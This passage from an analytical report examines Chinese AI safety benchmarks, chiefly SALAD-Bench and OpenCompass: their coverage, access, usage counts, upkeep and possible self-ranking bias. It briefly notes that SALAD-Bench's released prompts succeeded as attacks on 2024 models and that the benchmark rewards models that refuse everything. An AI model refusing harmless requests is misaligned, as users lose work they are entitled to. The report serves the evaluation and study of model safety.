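*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of methods for attacking generative models, places SALAD-Bench among the more comprehensive safety benchmarks because of its detailed categories. But a benchmark with detailed categories can still cover some harms far more than others, a problem Xie and colleagues criticise in earlier datasets. They found that ten of those datasets had less than a third as many tests about self-harm as about fraud.

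SALAD-Bench was not one of the ten, and the criticism applies to it only partly. Self-harm has 388 questions, more than either scams (349) or financial fraud (367). But fraud has eight categories with 2,439 questions in total, so it counts over six times as much as self-harm in the overall score.

Xie and colleagues also present their results alongside SALAD-Bench's. Mistral-7B (version 0.2) fulfilled 67.05% of their requests and Vicuna-7B, another open model, fulfilled 34.55%, which makes Vicuna look safer. On SALAD-Bench's base set, Mistral looks safer, with an unsafe rate of 19.86% against Vicuna's 55.54%. Xie and colleagues strongly caution against comparing the numbers directly, because the benchmarks differ in questions, settings and definitions of safety. These differences are a good reason for someone choosing between the two models to run more than one benchmark.

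*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a systematic review of open safety datasets, finds a lack of tests that resemble what real users write. SALAD-Bench does little to fill that gap, since a model wrote nearly three-quarters of its base questions. The review also finds that developers choose safety tests with little consistency and use only a small fraction of those available, which supports the case for a shared standard.

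### Who may use the data

Li and colleagues write that they restrict access to authorised researchers who follow strict ethical guidelines. But in the same paper's abstract they announce the release of the data and judge on GitHub, and the project's website links to both. The team also publishes the dataset on Hugging Face, under the name OpenSafetyLab, with a viewer for reading its rows in a browser. The listing mentions no approval process, so access looks much more open than the paper implies. It also states no licence, so a company planning commercial use would need to check the terms attached to the files.

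SALAD-Bench's open release lets anyone check its questions, but it also gives attackers 5,000 prompts that worked on the models of early 2024. Xie and colleagues instead restricted access to their dataset, citing the risk of misuse.

The released files have changed. In September 2025, OpenSafetyLab listed about 30,400 rows, last updated in March 2024. A year later, after an update in July 2026, it listed about 30,700. It also offers a second version of MD-Judge, built on the laboratory's InternLM2 instead of Mistral-7B, so new scores may not be comparable with those from 2024.

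## Who used the tools, what outsiders said and how they were kept up

Anyone can download OpenCompass and SALAD-Bench, and nobody has to report using them. Most of the evidence about their users therefore comes from counters on the sites that host the files.

### What the counts show

In late October 2026, OpenCompass had 7,554 stars on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. Ecosyste.ms also counted 894 forks (copies other users made, usually to change them) and 3,033 downloads in a month from PyPI, the standard source of Python packages. For SALAD-Bench, OpenSafetyLab's page on Hugging Face shows about 1,630 downloads of the questions, 1,340 of the original MD-Judge and 401 of the newer version. Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the past month.

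None of these figures shows how many people used the tools. A server that reinstalls OpenCompass every night can add 30 downloads a month to the PyPI count, while a company that copies the code from GitHub once and tests hundreds of models with it adds none. Stars accumulate over the years because few people remove them when they stop using a program.

Users opened 27 issues (bug reports and requests for help) on the OpenCompass code page in the past year, down from an average of nearly 300 a year before that. The drop could mean that fewer people are using the software, that it has fewer bugs, or that users now ask for help elsewhere, such as in the project's WeChat group.

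Meta's *Validation*, a how-to page for people who adapt its Llama models, lists OpenCompass as one of four projects that provide standard evaluations, along with the LM Evaluation Harness, HELM and BIG-bench. Meta suggests using such tools to check whether a model has got worse after further training, but doesn't say which is best. The OpenCompass team makes a stronger claim in its README, where it announces that Meta AI has recommended the platform. Meta also notes that torchtune, a library for adapting models, already connects to the LM Evaluation Harness, so Llama users can adopt that tool more easily. The listing shows that OpenCompass was known outside China.

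Published scores would be better evidence that people rely on the tools, but the counters don't record how many outside papers and model releases include such scores. The WildGuard and SORRY-Bench teams ran MD-Judge, but they were testing the judge itself, not relying on it to grade a model.

### A favourable assessment

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the October 2024 survey, recommends the laboratory to foreign safety institutes as one of five especially promising partners for technical research and evaluations. It cites OpenCompass and SALAD-Bench as key examples of the laboratory's work, and singles out SALAD-Bench's questions on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as relevant to the institutes' work.

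The reviewers also call OpenCompass widely used, citing the fact that it had more than ten times as many GitHub stars as FlagEval, a rival platform run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). They describe stars as an imperfect metric, because people can use FlagEval without starring it. The comparison shows only that OpenCompass was more popular than one rival. The reviewers also note that OpenCompass mainly measures what models can do, so its popularity is weak evidence of interest in safety testing.

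The survey also recommends the laboratory for international cooperation, but more because of its plans than its record. Its senior staff had attended international meetings on safety, but the reviewers knew of none that the laboratory had organised. It was more active at home, where it led a working group on safety evaluation whose 16 members included BAAI, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

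In March 2026 TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards, set up an AI safety working group chaired by the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for stronger international cooperation, including ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Shared tools would make such recognition easier, since a foreign institute could rerun a Chinese test before accepting its result.

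### A check on follow-through

In mid-2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined whether Chinese organisations maintain their safety benchmarks after launch. He checked three benchmarks and reported in *Abandoned?*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, that follow-through was lacking.

The GitHub page for Flames, the test of a model's values that the laboratory developed with Fudan University, had not changed since 11 December 2023, and the OpenCompass leaderboard still showed the results from that time. SuperCLUE-Safety, by a leading Chinese benchmarking group, had last added models in January 2024, although the group updated its other benchmarks at least weekly. The exception was the AI Safety Benchmark of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that was publishing new results every quarter.

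Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh, because he might have missed something and because developers can run some published benchmarks without help from the organisation that made them. In March 2026, he reported in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that he had overlooked CAICT's detailed tests of coding models and had been wrong to say that the scope of its benchmark had shrunk. Concordia AI's view is closer to his original one. It says that CAICT's published results narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations (made-up facts) and coding models.

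Besides Flames, the laboratory neglected OpenEGLab, a platform for AI governance that it launched in 2022. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes OpenEGLab as showing little visible activity in 2024. The platform's database of governance documents had several from 2023 but only one from 2024.

Ding did not examine SALAD-Bench, but the same check shows that its team has let its own ranking lapse while maintaining the parts that other people need to run the test. The leaderboard on Hugging Face dates from 25 March 2024, and the site lists the app as "sleeping", which usually means that nobody has opened it for a while. The team updated the newer MD-Judge in March 2025 and the question files in July 2026.

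### How the laboratory kept the software up

OpenCompass has been maintained much more steadily. Ecosyste.ms counted 254 commits, or saved changes to the code, by 63 people in the past year. Many of the updates are routine but necessary. In July 2026 its developers updated the connections to Google's and Anthropic's models to use the companies' latest interfaces. In September they revised the recommended settings for leading companies' models and reorganised the documentation.

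The work depends heavily on one person, though. Ecosyste.ms's measure of how widely contributors share the work implies that the most active contributor made about 42% of the past year's commits. The top contributor's share over the project's whole life is 11%.

In February 2026 the laboratory returned to both Flames and SALAD-Bench. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the DeepSafe toolkit, which includes more than 20 safety benchmarks. Lijun Li, the first author of SALAD-Bench, was one of the project's leaders. The team tested 14 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 13 models that also process images, and published leaderboards. This largely answers Ding's criticism of Flames, at least for that month.

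On text, closed models had an average safety rate of 0.7262 and open models 0.7162. Zhang and colleagues give the gap as 1.4%, which is the relative difference; the absolute difference is 1.0 percentage point. They compared five closed models with nine open ones, so the gap would disappear if one closed model had scored five percentage points lower. The gap was larger for models that process images, where closed models averaged 0.6000 and open models 0.5450.

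Two of the eight benchmarks in the text average, HaluEval and MedHallu, are about hallucinations. If each benchmark counts equally, a model that scores 50% on these two and 80% on the other six averages 72.5%, close to the figures above. A reader who mistakes that average for the share of harmful requests handled safely will think the model is more dangerous than it is.

DeepSafe makes up for one weakness of SALAD-Bench, which rewards a model for refusing everything. DeepSafe includes XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and Zhang and colleagues report the XSTest results separately.

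The toolkit also has a new judge model, ProGuard, which the laboratory trained on 87,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues offer it as an alternative to the benchmarks' original judges, such as MD-Judge. The SALAD-Bench instructions in the *DeepSafe* README, on the AI45Lab code page run by the laboratory's safety researchers, still include downloading the first version of MD-Judge. SALAD-Bench scores from the same toolkit can therefore come from different judges. The instructions may also be one reason the first version of MD-Judge gets over three times as many downloads as its successor.

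The same instructions use only the base set, which is the easier part of the benchmark, so a user who follows them may judge the model too favourably.

DeepSafe works much like OpenCompass but is separate software, so a team that wants to measure both capability and safety has to install and learn two systems. The laboratory could instead have added SALAD-Bench to OpenCompass, which already had thousands of followers.

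### Ranking its own models

The laboratory trains AI models and publishes tests that rank them, so it could benefit from tests that favor its own models. Two published results are evidence against such bias.

The first is from the SALAD-Bench paper, in which Li and colleagues report that the laboratory's own InternLM-20B scored 3.85% on the multiple-choice questions. A team determined to flatter the laboratory would probably have left this out, but publishing it did the laboratory little harm, because a score that low shows little about the model's safety. Three options can form seven combinations of one or more letters, so a model that picked a combination at random would score about 14%. InternLM-20B probably refused many questions or answered in a form that the marking program couldn't read.

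The second is from DeepSafe, which places InternLM3-8B in the third of four tiers for text safety.

| Tier | Overall safety rate | Representative models |
|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.77 | Qwen3, Claude |
| Second | 0.74–0.76 | GPT-4o, Llama 3 |
| Third | 0.71–0.74 | InternLM3, DeepSeek |
| Fourth | Below 0.71 | Kimi, Gemini Flash |

InternLM3-8B placed in the third of four tiers, but it was one of the smallest models tested. It shares that tier with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and ranks above models from Google and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. A laboratory that wanted to promote its model could be content with this result.

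Neither result rules out subtler bias. The owner of a ranking can bias it without falsifying a score, because it also chooses the benchmarks, the judge, the competing models and the publication date. The academic leaderboard in the OpenCompass paper leaves out the laboratory's own models, so it offers no evidence of how the laboratory treats them.

OpenCompass's updates also follow the laboratory's product releases. In July 2025 the team added support for the benchmarks used to evaluate Intern-S1, and in February 2026 it did the same for Intern-S1-Pro. This helps outsiders check the laboratory's claims about those models. It also puts the tests the laboratory chose for its own models on a platform its competitors use.

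The most serious concern is CompassBench, because the laboratory holds the secret questions. If the questions reached the people who train Intern models, those models would gain an advantage that outsiders could not detect from the scores. There is no evidence that this has happened, but only an outside auditor with access to the questions could rule it out.

BAAI has the same problem as Shanghai AI Laboratory, since it also develops large models while running FlagEval. CAICT is better placed in this respect because it is a think tank that mainly works on policy, standards and testing, but it discloses much less.

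### How other Chinese evaluators publish

| Safety evaluation | Are the scored models named? | Signs of upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | Yes | Leaderboard from March 2024; question files updated in July 2026 |
| Flames | Yes | No update between December 2023 and Ding's check in mid-2025; rerun in DeepSafe in February 2026 |
| SuperCLUE-Safety | Yes | No new models between January 2024 and Ding's check |
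| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark | Mostly not | Quarterly results; major revision in February 2026 |

CAICT, which mostly leaves out companies' names, has also published most regularly. The two may be connected, though four cases are too few to prove it. CAICT needs companies to keep taking part, and Ding credits its partnership with an industry alliance for bringing them in. A company risks less by taking part if a bad result won't carry its name, and it can still advertise a good one. SALAD-Bench's team could publish embarrassing scores without permission, but no company had a reason to want the leaderboard updated.

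According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT's study of coding models tested 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The study didn't say which models received which rating, so a regulator can learn from it that the problem is common, but a company choosing among the 15 can't tell which two were rated high risk.

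CAICT plans to add deception, loss of control and the safety of AI agents to its 2026 version. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these, and Concordia AI couldn't say when the rest would follow.

CAICT observes that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones give more weight to malicious intent and the risks of the most advanced models. Flames fits the Chinese pattern, since its morality category includes traditional values such as harmony and courtesy. SALAD-Bench is closer to the foreign pattern, probably because it took many of its questions from Anthropic. That focus makes it easier for researchers abroad to use, but less useful to a Chinese company that needs to show it complies with local rules.

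Open release is therefore an established practice in Chinese safety evaluation, but not the norm. Even when an evaluator publishes its questions and names the models it tested, the results become outdated unless someone repeats the tests.

Concordia AI built its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to test models repeatedly. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post introducing the platform, argues that developers' assessments of their own models lack independent verification and that occasional outside tests don't show changes over time. The platform tracks models from 15 developers for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it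 reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

A static benchmark from 2024 could have revealed such changes only if someone had kept running it on new models. Most of SALAD-Bench's questions are about harmful content and misuse, so even regular runs would reveal little about loss of control. Concordia AI doesn't train models that compete in its rankings, which gives it an advantage over the laboratory as an evaluator. But it isn't fully independent of the laboratory, because the two organisations jointly wrote a framework in 2025 for managing frontier AI risks.

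Shanghai may put more public money into AI evaluation. In August 2026 Jiemian News reported that the city's five-year plan for emerging industries includes building infrastructure for it. The laboratory is an obvious candidate for the work because the city already funds it, but Jiemian's summary of the plan mentions neither the laboratory nor open access. The city could pay for another platform that anyone can use, or for a testing service that, like CAICT's, does not publish most of the names.
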